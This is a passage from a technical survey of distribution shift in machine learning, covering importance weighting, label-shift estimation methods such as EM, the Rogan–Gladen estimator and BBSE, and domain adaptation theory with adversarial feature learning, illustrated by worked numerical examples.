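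Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009), who invented kernel mean matching, report in *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* that it helps most, and most consistently, when the learner produces a simpler predictor than the data would justify. Their chapter, also in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, covers Shimodaira's example, a detailed study of breast cancer data, many other standard datasets and measurements of gene activity. With a learner that was too simple, weighting could raise performance from near chance to almost that of a learner with the right complexity. But when cross-validation had already chosen the complexity, weighting usually made no difference or slightly worsened the results.

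In another chapter of the same book, Ben-David objected to density-ratio estimation in general. Two distributions can interleave so finely, like the odd- and even-numbered points in the first section, that no ordinary method can distinguish their samples, even though the distributions don't overlap and no weighting can work. He argued that no finite sample gives a reliable estimate without some restriction on the possible distributions.

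Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, prove under restrictions of this kind that KLIEP's error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n. They assume that the true ratio lies between two positive constants and that the family of candidate weight functions is not too complex. An analyst can't confirm these assumptions from the samples alone.

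### Does a good model need weights?

If the analyst in Shimodaira's example had fitted a cubic curve instead of a line, the weights would have been unnecessary. The course slides *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) give the general argument. Suppose the model contains the true rule p(y|x), with parameters θ*. At any single input x, the expected log-likelihood is highest at θ*, so its average over any distribution of inputs is also highest there. Ordinary maximum likelihood therefore approaches θ* whether the inputs come from the training or the deployment distribution, and weighting only adds variance.

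Critics concluded that a sufficiently flexible model makes weighting unnecessary. Sugiyama and colleagues replied that a very flexible model has very high variance when data are limited. The analyst must therefore choose a model of intermediate complexity, normally by cross-validation, which needs the weights under covariate shift. This is a good argument for weighting the evaluation, as Zadrozny did, but a weaker one for weighting the training, because the analyst could train several unweighted models and choose the one with the best weighted cross-validation score.

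The choice of λ depends on how wrong the model is. In another simulation, Kanamori and Shimodaira fitted a quadratic curve to data with an added cubic term, using training inputs that they had partly chosen. The criterion gave values of λ near 0 when the cubic term was small, and these values approached 1 as the term grew. The criterion can therefore be used to adjust the weighting even when the analyst doesn't know in advance whether the model is adequate.

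More recent theory has largely confirmed both sides. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that unweighted maximum likelihood achieves the best possible worst-case rate when the model contains the true rule. They also show that the weighted version is optimal in some settings when the model doesn't contain the true rule. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright studied flexible kernel models in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*. They show that if the weights have an upper limit, an unweighted fit is close to optimal as long as the analyst chooses the right amount of regularisation, the penalty on complicated functions. That amount depends on the limit, so the analyst still needs to know something about the shift. If the weights have no limit but a finite variance, the method they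 prove near-optimal uses weights and caps the largest ones.

### Deep networks

Deep networks are flexible enough to fit every training example, which might make importance weights seem unnecessary. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights can also stop having much effect. In their experiments, weighting some classes more heavily than others changed a network's predictions early in training, but the difference faded as training continued.

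A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has two training points, one of class A at x = −1 and one of class B at x = 1, and B has 16 times the weight. The classifier calculates a score ax + b and predicts B if it is positive. For confident predictions, the usual logistic loss is close to e^(−margin), where the margin is the score in favour of the correct class. The total loss is then about

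16 e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b))

For any a, this loss is lowest at b = ½ ln 16 ≈ 1.39, which puts the boundary between the classes at x = −1.39/a. At a = 2, the boundary is at −0.69, so the weight has a large effect. But both points are already on the correct side, and the classifier can keep reducing its loss by increasing a. At a = 10, the boundary is at −0.14, and with further training it approaches 0, where it would be without weights.

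Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. In the example, it does this by stopping *a* from growing. But the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as the weights, and there is no obvious reason for any particular strength to produce the right correction. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

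Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the loss function. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, so a slightly larger margin can cancel even a large weight. They propose losses that fall more slowly. With a loss of 1/margin, the total in the example is 16/(a + b) + 1/(a − b), which is lowest at b = 0.6a. The boundary then stays at −0.6 however large a becomes. In experiments with neural networks, test accuracy was up to 9% higher with their weighted loss than with the weighted version of the usual loss.

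The effect of importance weighting fades only in training. A network that makes no errors on its training examples still makes errors on held-out ones, so weighting those errors can change the estimate of how well it will do in deployment. Image and text inputs, though, have thousands of dimensions, and a small shift in each could reduce the effective size of even a very large test set to a handful of examples.

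## Changed class proportions and how to estimate them

Importance weights are much simpler if only the class proportions change, which is called prior probability shift or label shift. Every case in a class gets the same weight, which is the class's share in deployment divided by its share in training. A classifier with two classes needs only two weights, even if each input is an image with thousands of pixels. But the deployment cases have no labels, so the analyst can't simply count how many belong to each class.

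Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, recall meeting this problem while classifying the pixels of remote-sensing images by land cover, because the share of forest or city differs greatly from one image to the next. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published their solution in 2002 in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The paper's main example is a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. The disease rate in the training data is therefore 50%, but doctors may use the classifier where the rate is far lower and unknown.

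### Correcting the probabilities

Suppose first that the new rate is known. Bayes' rule gives the classifier's probability in training as

p_train(y|x) = p(x|y) p_train(y) / p_train(x)

The same rule holds in deployment, with the same p(x|y). Dividing one equation by the other removes p(x|y) and leaves

p_deploy(y|x) = p_train(y|x) × [p_deploy(y) / p_train(y)] × [p_train(x) / p_deploy(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so we can drop it. We can then correct the classifier's output without retraining it, by multiplying each class's probability by that class's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, if the case-control classifier gives a patient an 88.9% chance of being ill, the odds are 8 to 1. If only 1% of the population is ill, the weights are 0.02 for "ill" and 1.98 for "healthy". The odds fall to 0.08 to 1, which is a probability of 7.5%.

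If the new rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues use the training rate as their first estimate and then repeat two steps. They correct each deployment case's probability using the current estimate, then average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models when some data, here the labels, are missing. Repeating the steps never lowers the likelihood of the deployment inputs.

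Suppose the classifier gives only two scores, high and low. In training, 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people get the high score. With equal numbers of ill and healthy people, a high score means an 88.9% chance of illness and a low score means an 18.2% chance. In deployment, 31 of 100 patients get the high score.

1. In the first round, the estimated rate is still 50%, so the probabilities need no correction. Their average is 0.31 × 88.9% + 0.69 × 18.2% = 40.1%.
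2. In the second round, the weights are 0.401/0.5 = 0.802 for "ill" and 1.198 for "healthy". The probabilities fall to 84.3% and 13.0%, and their average is 35.1%.

The next three rounds give 32.6%, 31.3% and 30.7%, and the estimate settles at 30%. This fits the data exactly, since 30 ill and 70 healthy patients would produce 24 + 7 = 31 high scores. Saerens and colleagues warn that EM can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. That should not happen here, because with p(x|y) fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in the class proportions, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

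They also give a test of whether the rate has changed. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods at the new and old rates. With two classes and no real change, it exceeds 6.6 only about 1% of the time in large samples. In the example it is 8.2, so even a sample of 100 patients gives good evidence of a change.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists already had a formula that gives the 30% directly. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. If q is the true prevalence, the share of people who test positive is

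r = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

q = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 31% of people test positive, the estimated share who are ill is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. The adjustment matters most for rare diseases. If 1% of people were ill, 10.7% would test positive, and about 93% of those would be healthy. The 55% estimate for the clinic's second site uses the same formula, with old age treated as a positive test.

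The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, because the test is then equally likely to be positive for ill and healthy people. It can also give impossible estimates, such as −2.9% if only 8% tested positive in the example. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator based on the formula, warns that such results are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. In a small sample, they can also arise by chance.

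### Saerens's experiments

By 2002, the standard way to estimate new class proportions was a version of this formula for any number of classes. It uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives members of each class each possible label. Saerens and colleagues compared this method with EM on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two classes and 20 inputs. They trained a neural network on 500 cases from each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

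| True share of one class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy using the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 57.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
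| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM came closer to the true share in nearly every row, and it improved accuracy almost as much as knowing that share would have. According to the abstract, the correction always improves accuracy when the proportions have changed, but it made no difference at 40% and 60%. When the proportions had not changed, it slightly reduced accuracy, which is a reason to test for a change first. The test detected every real change and raised no false alarms.

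The comparison probably understates how well the confusion matrix method works. Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its own training data, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new cases. If the measured error rates are too low, the formula corrects too little. A classifier that was right 90% of the time in both classes would flag 18% of cases before any correction when the true share was 10%, and the "corrected" estimate in the table is almost exactly that.

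They also used three medical datasets, training on 50 cases from each class and testing where 20% of people had the condition. EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders. It estimated the 20% share as 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, respectively. Despite the larger gains for diabetes and liver disorders, accuracy on both remained below the 80% that declaring everyone healthy would have achieved.

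### Counting without classifying

Sometimes only the class proportions matter. Saerens and colleagues mention brain tumours with several types of cell, where the proportions can affect the patient's prognosis but the type of any single cell does not matter. In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, Forman (2005) called the task of estimating proportions "quantification" and gave the example of tracking how many news articles each month are about terrorism.

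The obvious method, classifying every article and counting the positives, is accurate only if the false positives and false negatives cancel out. Even a good classifier can therefore give a poor estimate. If it detects 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, the errors cancel only when a third of the cases are positive. When 5% are positive, the estimate is 13.5%, and when 95% are positive, it is 76.5%. More training data doesn't solve this unless it makes the classifier nearly perfect.

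Forman's adjusted count is

positives = (flagged − false positive rate × total) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since the true positive rate is the sensitivity and the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Forman measured both rates by cross-validation and restricted the estimate to between zero and the total.

Averaging the classifier's probabilities, which may seem a better way to allow for its uncertainty, gives an estimate that depends on the class proportions in training. Forman called the idea "ill-conceived" for this reason. In the earlier example, it gives 40.1%, which is the result of EM's first round, before the later rounds correct for the training proportions. Under covariate shift, though, averaging the probabilities is exactly right, and the clinic got its 15% estimate this way.

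Forman also proposed a mixture model, which uses the classifier's scores without converting them into yes-or-no answers. It records how the scores are distributed among training positives and among training negatives, then finds the mix of the two distributions that best fits the deployment scores.

He tested the three methods on 21 text classification tasks, with 10 to 200 positive training examples and test sets that were 5% to 95% positive. Simple counting was consistently biased. The mixture model's estimates were off by an average of about 6 percentage points with only 10 positive training examples, and about 2 points with 50 or 200. Adjusted count needed about 200 positive training examples to be competitive overall. But with 50, it was more accurate than the mixture model when positives were rare in the test set, because the mixture model tended to overestimate slightly.

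Forman compared the effort of building a quantifier with that of labeling a random sample by hand. An estimate of 40% ± 10% takes about 100 labels, and one of 4% ± 1% takes about 1,500. For a single count, hand labeling may be less work. Automatic methods are worth building when someone needs a new count every day or has hundreds of classes to count.

### Black box shift estimation

In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola brought the confusion-matrix method to deep learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, under the name black box shift estimation (BBSE). They solve

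w = C⁻¹ μ

Here C is the confusion matrix from held-out training data, which gives the share of cases with each combination of predicted and true class. μ lists the shares of deployment cases that the classifier assigns to each class, and w contains the class weights. Lipton and colleagues set any negative weights to zero and retrain the classifier with the resulting weights. Dirk Tasche identifies the estimator as adjusted count in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify*, edited by Bunse, González and colleagues (2024). Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the idea as early as 1966.

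Their main addition was a guarantee. With n labelled training cases, m deployment cases and k classes, the squared error of the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most

(c/σ²) × (‖w‖² ln n / n + k ln m / m)

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which is zero if the classifier's outputs can't separate some of the classes. The number of input variables doesn't appear, because the method uses only the classifier's outputs. The bound grows with the size of the weights, so Lipton and colleagues recommend building a training set with equal classes if the future proportions are unknown.

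On images of handwritten digits, BBSE's error shrank faster with more data than that of a version of kernel mean matching designed for label shift, which could not handle more than about 8,000 images. Comparing the classifier's outputs on training and deployment images also provided a test for shift. When half of the fives were removed from the training data, this test detected the change more reliably than a leading test that compared the images directly.

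### Calibrated probabilities

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) divides the modern methods into two families. The first uses the confusion matrix and includes BBSE and its variant RLLS, which pulls the weights towards 1 to make them more stable. The second maximises the likelihood, as Saerens's procedure does.

The two families give the same answer when the classifier outputs only two scores, as in the example that converged to 30%. With more scores, maximum likelihood can use the difference between a 55% and a 95% probability, which a confusion matrix of yes-or-no predictions ignores. But the probabilities must then be well calibrated, meaning that about 55% of training cases scored 55% are positive.

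Poor calibration can cause large errors. Suppose the two-score classifier is overconfident and reports 99% and 2% instead of 88.9% and 18.2%. If 1% of deployment patients are ill, 10.7% get the high score. EM then estimates that about 10% are ill, ten times the true rate. Adjusted count still gives 1% because it uses measured error rates instead of the reported probabilities.

Recalibration needs only labelled data from the training distribution. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar argued for a type of recalibration that adjusts the classifier's overall confidence and adds a separate correction for each class. They found maximum likelihood hard to beat after this step.

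### When the estimates are wrong

All these methods assume that each class looks the same as in training. Suppose 30% of deployment patients are ill, but their illness is milder, so only 50% of them get the high score. Then 22% of all patients get the high score, and adjusted count estimates that 17% are ill. EM gives the same estimate, and nothing in the unlabelled data reveals the mistake.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested methods for estimating class proportions under different kinds of shift. Many methods stayed accurate when class proportions changed, but when p(x|y) changed too, all of them became markedly less accurate, including Saerens's procedure. Adding up a classifier's predicted probabilities should in theory be the best method under covariate shift, but the experiments supported this only where class proportions were not expected to change much.

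One possible fix is to divide each class into hidden subclasses, such as mild and severe cases, and assume that the subclass proportions change but the distribution of x within each subclass does not. This allows p(x|y) to change with the mix of subclasses. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes an algorithm of this kind.

A new class causes a similar error. If 30% of patients have the original illness and another 10% have a new illness that produces the high score half the time, 35% get the high score. The estimate for the original illness is then 36% instead of 30%. BBSE's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it requires every deployment class to appear in the training data.

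Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimate can be too imprecise to use when the classes are hard to tell apart. Adjusted count divides the sampling error by the difference between the true and false positive rates. With 1,000 deployment cases, 30% of them positive, the estimate's standard error is about 2 percentage points if the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%, but about 16 points if those rates are 55% and 45%.

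Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label-shift assumption by weighting the training inputs with the estimated class weights and comparing them with the deployment inputs. A mismatch can refute the assumption, but as with the ages at the clinic, the assumption may still be false if the inputs match.

### Recent comparisons and the LeQua competition

According to Tasche's paper in the volume edited by Bunse and colleagues, a method proposed by Jerome Friedman seems to beat EM on many real datasets. It is a form of adjusted count that flags a case when its estimated probability of belonging to the class exceeds the class's share of the training data, rather than 50%. This threshold maximizes the difference between the true and false positive rates. It can matter a great deal for a rare class, because few cases reach 50%. Tasche finds the method's advantage over EM somewhat surprising,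 since both rely on estimated probabilities.

In the same volume, Gomes, Zalewski and Maletzke compared 19 methods and combinations of methods on 100 datasets, ranking them by error on each. The best single method, DyS, fits a mixture of score distributions, as Forman's model does, and had an average rank of 7.8. Adjusted count averaged 12, simple counting 16 and adding up the probabilities 17. A system that used each dataset's characteristics to choose a method averaged 6.1, but the difference from DyS was not statistically significant. Combining five methods chosen at random did as well as DyS, so the choice among the better methods may not matter much.

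LeQua is a quantification competition first held in 2022. *An overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes the second edition, in which teams estimated class proportions in sets of Amazon product reviews. Three tasks involved label shift: separating positive from negative reviews, sorting products into 28 categories, and estimating the distribution of star ratings. The entries included a regularised form of maximum likelihood and several ensembles. The organisers consider it settled that classifying each item and counting the predicted labels usually gives poor estimates.

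The fourth task involved covariate shift, which quantification research had mostly neglected. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that estimating proportions is generally harder under covariate shift or concept drift and often requires extra assumptions or knowledge of the subject. For example, if a team learns to recognise opinions in one part of a social network and estimates how common they are in another, it could face covariate shift, and adjusted count would then be the wrong correction.

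## Amazon reviews and the theory of domain adaptation

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift both reweight the training cases, so they can't help with inputs that the training data lack entirely. Suppose someone trains a classifier on book reviews and applies it to reviews of kitchen appliances. The appliance reviews will contain words such as "leaks" that book reviewers hardly ever use, and no weighting of the book reviews can show whether "leaks" is praise or a complaint. Research on domain adaptation deals with such cases. The learner has labelled data from one domain, the source, and must predict labels in another, the target, for which it usually has only unlabelled data.

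### Shared words as a bridge

In *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) studied domain adaptation using Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The classifier had to decide whether a review was positive (more than three stars) or negative (fewer than three). Each product type had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative labelled reviews, plus some unlabelled ones. This balance meant there was no label shift, and the difficulty came mainly from vocabulary. Reviewers might praise a book as "well-written" and a camera as "reliable", but they use words like "good" and "terrible" for both.

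Their method, structural correspondence learning, uses the shared words to connect the others. Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, had introduced it for part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word as a noun, verb and so on. For reviews, it works as follows:

1. Choose "pivots", which are words that are common in both domains and help to predict the rating in the source.
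2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the rest of a review whether the pivot occurs in it. This requires no ratings, so it can use unlabelled reviews from both domains.
3. Collect the weights of all these classifiers in a matrix and compress it into a small number of directions. Each direction converts the words of a review into one new feature.
4. Train the sentiment classifier on the labelled source reviews, using the new features as well as the original words.

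If "well-written" and "reliable" both tend to appear alongside "excellent", each raises the value of the same new feature. The classifier learns from the book ratings that this feature goes with positive reviews. It then treats "reliable" as a sign of a positive review, even if no labelled review contains the word.

Blitzer and colleagues measured the error due to adaptation, meaning the extra mistakes a classifier makes because it was trained on a different product type. Their version of the method reduced this error by an average of 46% compared with ordinary training on the source product type, and by 30% compared with the original version. Suppose a classifier trained on kitchen reviews is right about 86% of new kitchen reviews, and one trained on book reviews is right about 76% of them. Removing 46% of that ten-point gap would raise the second classifier's accuracy to 80.6%.

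Ziser and Reichart (2016) later combined the idea with neural networks in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*. Their network compresses the other words in a review into a few numbers from which it can predict the pivots. Both versions assume that the pivots keep their meaning across domains and that words which appear alongside similar words affect the rating in similar ways. In *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces*, Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) gave formal assumptions under which such links allow a learner to adapt to the target domain using only source labels, even when important target words never occur in the source.

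### A bound on the target error

The 2007 paper also identified a measure of similarity between domains that correlated well with how well a classifier would transfer. A company could use it to choose a few product types to label whose classifiers would work for many others. The theory behind such a measure comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, developed it further. The 2010 version states that, for every classifier h in a chosen family,

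ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates in the source and the target. Two classifiers in the family may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. The term λ is the lowest total ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in the family can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

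The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong about a target case, then either h* is also wrong about it or the two disagree. So

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)

The two classifiers' disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher in the target than in the source, by the definition of the distance. They can disagree about a source case only if one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

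For example, suppose h misclassifies 5% of source cases, no pair's disagreement rate changes by more than 10 percentage points from source to target, and h* misclassifies 3% of source cases and 4% of target cases. The target error of h is then at most 5 + 10 + (3 + 4) = 22%.

The distance counts only the differences between the domains that some pair of classifiers in the family would reveal. This is an advantage over the usual measures, such as the largest difference in the probability of any event, which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples without further assumptions. In the earlier example with odd- and even-numbered points on a line, the two domains don't overlap. But the distance is close to 0, because the classifiers are thresholds and any two thresholds disagree on nearly the same share of odd points as of even points. Any threshold that does well on one set does badly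 on the other, so λ is about 1 and the adaptation still fails.

### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

An analyst can estimate a simpler version of the distance, based on single classifiers instead of pairs, with the kind of classifier that can also supply importance weights, one that predicts which sample an unlabelled case came from. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier's error rate is e, the proxy distance is

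2(1 − 2e)

To see why, suppose the classifier labels as "target" a share a of target cases and a share b of source cases. Its error rate e is ½(1 − a) + ½b, so 1 − 2e equals a − b. An error rate of 50% gives a distance of 0, 10% gives 1.6, and 0% gives 2.

In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues used this to explain why structural correspondence learning had worked for part-of-speech tagging. The source data were 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target data were biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing each word and its context: the original three million yes-or-no features, 200 random combinations of them, and 200 combinations chosen by structural correspondence learning.

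| Representation | Training loss in the source | Proxy distance | Tagging error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a classifier could tell which domain a word came from about 95% of the time. The random combinations hid the difference, but they also hid the information needed for tagging. Structural correspondence learning kept both the source loss and the distance low and had the lowest target error. But compared with the original features, it reduced the error by less than four percentage points while reducing the distance by almost 90%, so the distance is a poor predictor of the size of the improvement.

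The proxy is also unsafe to use in the bound, because it is too low if anything, and a guarantee requires a number that is certain to be high enough. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally hard, so the one an analyst trains may miss differences that a better one would find. The distance based on single classifiers is also no larger than the one based on pairs. A proxy of 1.6 already makes the middle term at least 0.8, which allows a target error of 80% before adding the other two terms.

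Limited data make matters worse. When the analyst estimates the distance from m unlabelled cases per domain, the bound needs an extra margin of

4√((2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where D is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the family and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a linear classifier with 1,600 words and 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, this margin is about 970 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type.

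Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge in the 2010 article that they have far too few reviews for a meaningful numerical bound, so they use the theory to rank sources instead. When clothing reviews were the target, sources at a greater proxy distance from the target led to higher target error, as the theory predicts.

### Why the third term needs target labels

The first two terms involve only source labels and unlabelled data, but λ includes ε_T(h*), an error rate in the target. Suppose "unpredictable" is praise for the plot of a novel and a complaint about an oven. A classifier that uses only this word can't be right in both domains. The unlabelled oven reviews don't reveal the problem, because they show how often people write "unpredictable" but not how many stars those people give.

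In ordinary learning, a high error on the training data reveals that a family of classifiers is too simple. In domain adaptation, every classifier that matters could have a low source error while none does well in both domains. The 2010 article points out that an analyst with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately could train on those labels and skip the adaptation.

For product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible. They reason that one classifier could give positive weight to every positive word and negative weight to every negative one, whatever the product. This is plausible for most words, and their experiments support it for these products. But the assumption depends on knowledge about reviews, and it wouldn't carry over to a task where the same input has different correct answers in the two domains.

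A few target labels can still help. The 2010 article analyses a learner that minimises a weighted average of its target and source errors:

α ε_T(h) + (1 − α) ε_S(h)

A higher α makes the learner rely more on the small target sample and less on the large but less relevant source sample. The best α depends on the sample sizes, the complexity of the family and the total difference between the domains, including λ. In theory, with values chosen to resemble the review data, it is best to ignore the source altogether once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, even if the supply of source reviews is infinite. The exact figure depends on a simplified upper bound, but the reasoning is sound because more source data reduce random error without reducing the error caused by the difference between the domains. In the experiments, the α that minimised the approximate bound also gave a low test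 error.

### What no algorithm can do

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues prove that a better algorithm cannot, in general, avoid the need for the bound's unmeasurable term. They consider three assumptions: that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, that some classifier in the family does well in both domains, and that p(y|x) stays the same. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions are not enough to guarantee that any algorithm without target labels will do well in the target domain.

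The odd and even points show what happens without a good joint classifier. An example with one-word reviews shows why similar inputs matter. The source reviews are split evenly between "gripping", which is positive, and "dull", which is negative. The target reviews are split evenly between "sturdy" and "flimsy". In one possible world "sturdy" is positive and "flimsy" negative, and in another the labels are reversed. In either world, each word has a fixed meaning, so p(y|x) is the same in both domains, and a linear classifier with the right weight for each word would make no mistakes. But the learner receives the same data in both worlds, so if it classifies 90% of target reviews correctly in one, it classifies only 10% correctly in the other.

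Ben-David and colleagues also show that importance weighting is unreliable in this setting. Two problems can look identical in the available data, yet weighting the source cases to match the target inputs greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other.

These results do not rule out methods that use more information or stronger assumptions. A handful of target labels would settle the meaning of "sturdy". So would longer reviews in which "sturdy" often appears with "excellent", provided that words used in similar contexts can be treated alike, as structural correspondence learning assumes. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the required sample can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also describe settings where most of that sample can be unlabelled target data, which are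 often easy to collect, and where the learner needs no more labelled source data than in ordinary learning.

### Adversarial features

The bound suggests a way to design features as well as judge them. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues proposed an algorithm that would directly minimise a combination of the source error and the distance between domains. Neural networks made this practical. Ajakan and colleagues in 2014, and Ganin and colleagues in 2016, developed the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Its feature network converts each input into a list of numbers, which a label classifier uses to predict the label and a domain classifier uses to predict whether the input came from the source or the target.

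The domain classifier learns to make as few mistakes as possible. The feature network learns to minimise

(label loss on the source) − μ × (domain classifier's loss)

so it tries to help the label classifier and mislead the domain classifier, with μ setting the balance. In practice, a single training procedure can do both. The domain classifier sends its correction signal, the gradient, back to the feature network, and the program reverses its sign on the way. If the domain classifier ends up guessing at random however well it trains, the proxy distance is 0.

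This makes the first two terms of the bound small, but the third now depends on the features, and training can increase it. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ labels every input in both domains correctly.

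Suppose the feature network adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But a feature above ½ has label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the labels are reversed below ½. Any prediction from a feature is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's error rates in the two domains sum to 1, so one that makes no errors on the source gets every target case wrong.

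A better feature network would convert each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1. The features would match just as well, and the labels would match too. The training objective gives both networks the same score, and only target labels could show which one to use. The original inputs satisfy the covariate shift assumption because each has a fixed label. The x − 1 mapping creates the conflict by giving the same feature value to inputs with different labels.

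Zhao and colleagues also prove that matching features must cause errors when the class proportions differ. The reason is easy to see with two classes. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts "positive" equally often in both. If 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive, a classifier with no source errors predicts 50% positives in the target and therefore gets at least 40% of target cases wrong. Their theorem covers features that match only partly:

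ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the domains' class proportions, and d_Z is the same distance between their feature distributions. Both range from 0 to 1. The inequality applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. The bound is loose, and in the 50% and 90% example it guarantees only that the total error is at least about 7%. This problem would not have shown up in Blitzer's review data, because the classes were balanced.

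To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to recognise digits in one collection of images and applied it to another, using three collections with different proportions of each digit. In all four pairings they reported, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This agrees with the theorem, but the class proportions may not have caused the whole decline, because the network could also have matched one digit in the source with a different digit in the target. Whatever the cause, a developer without target labels would not know when to stop training.

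Later work looked for looser requirements. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that seek both invariant features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. It proposes instead matching the features within each class and using estimated class weights, like those in the previous section, to account for the change in proportions. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a general trade-off in which making the features more alike can raise the lowest error one classifier can achieve in both domains. That error still cannot be calculated without target labels.

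### Comparisons with ordinary training

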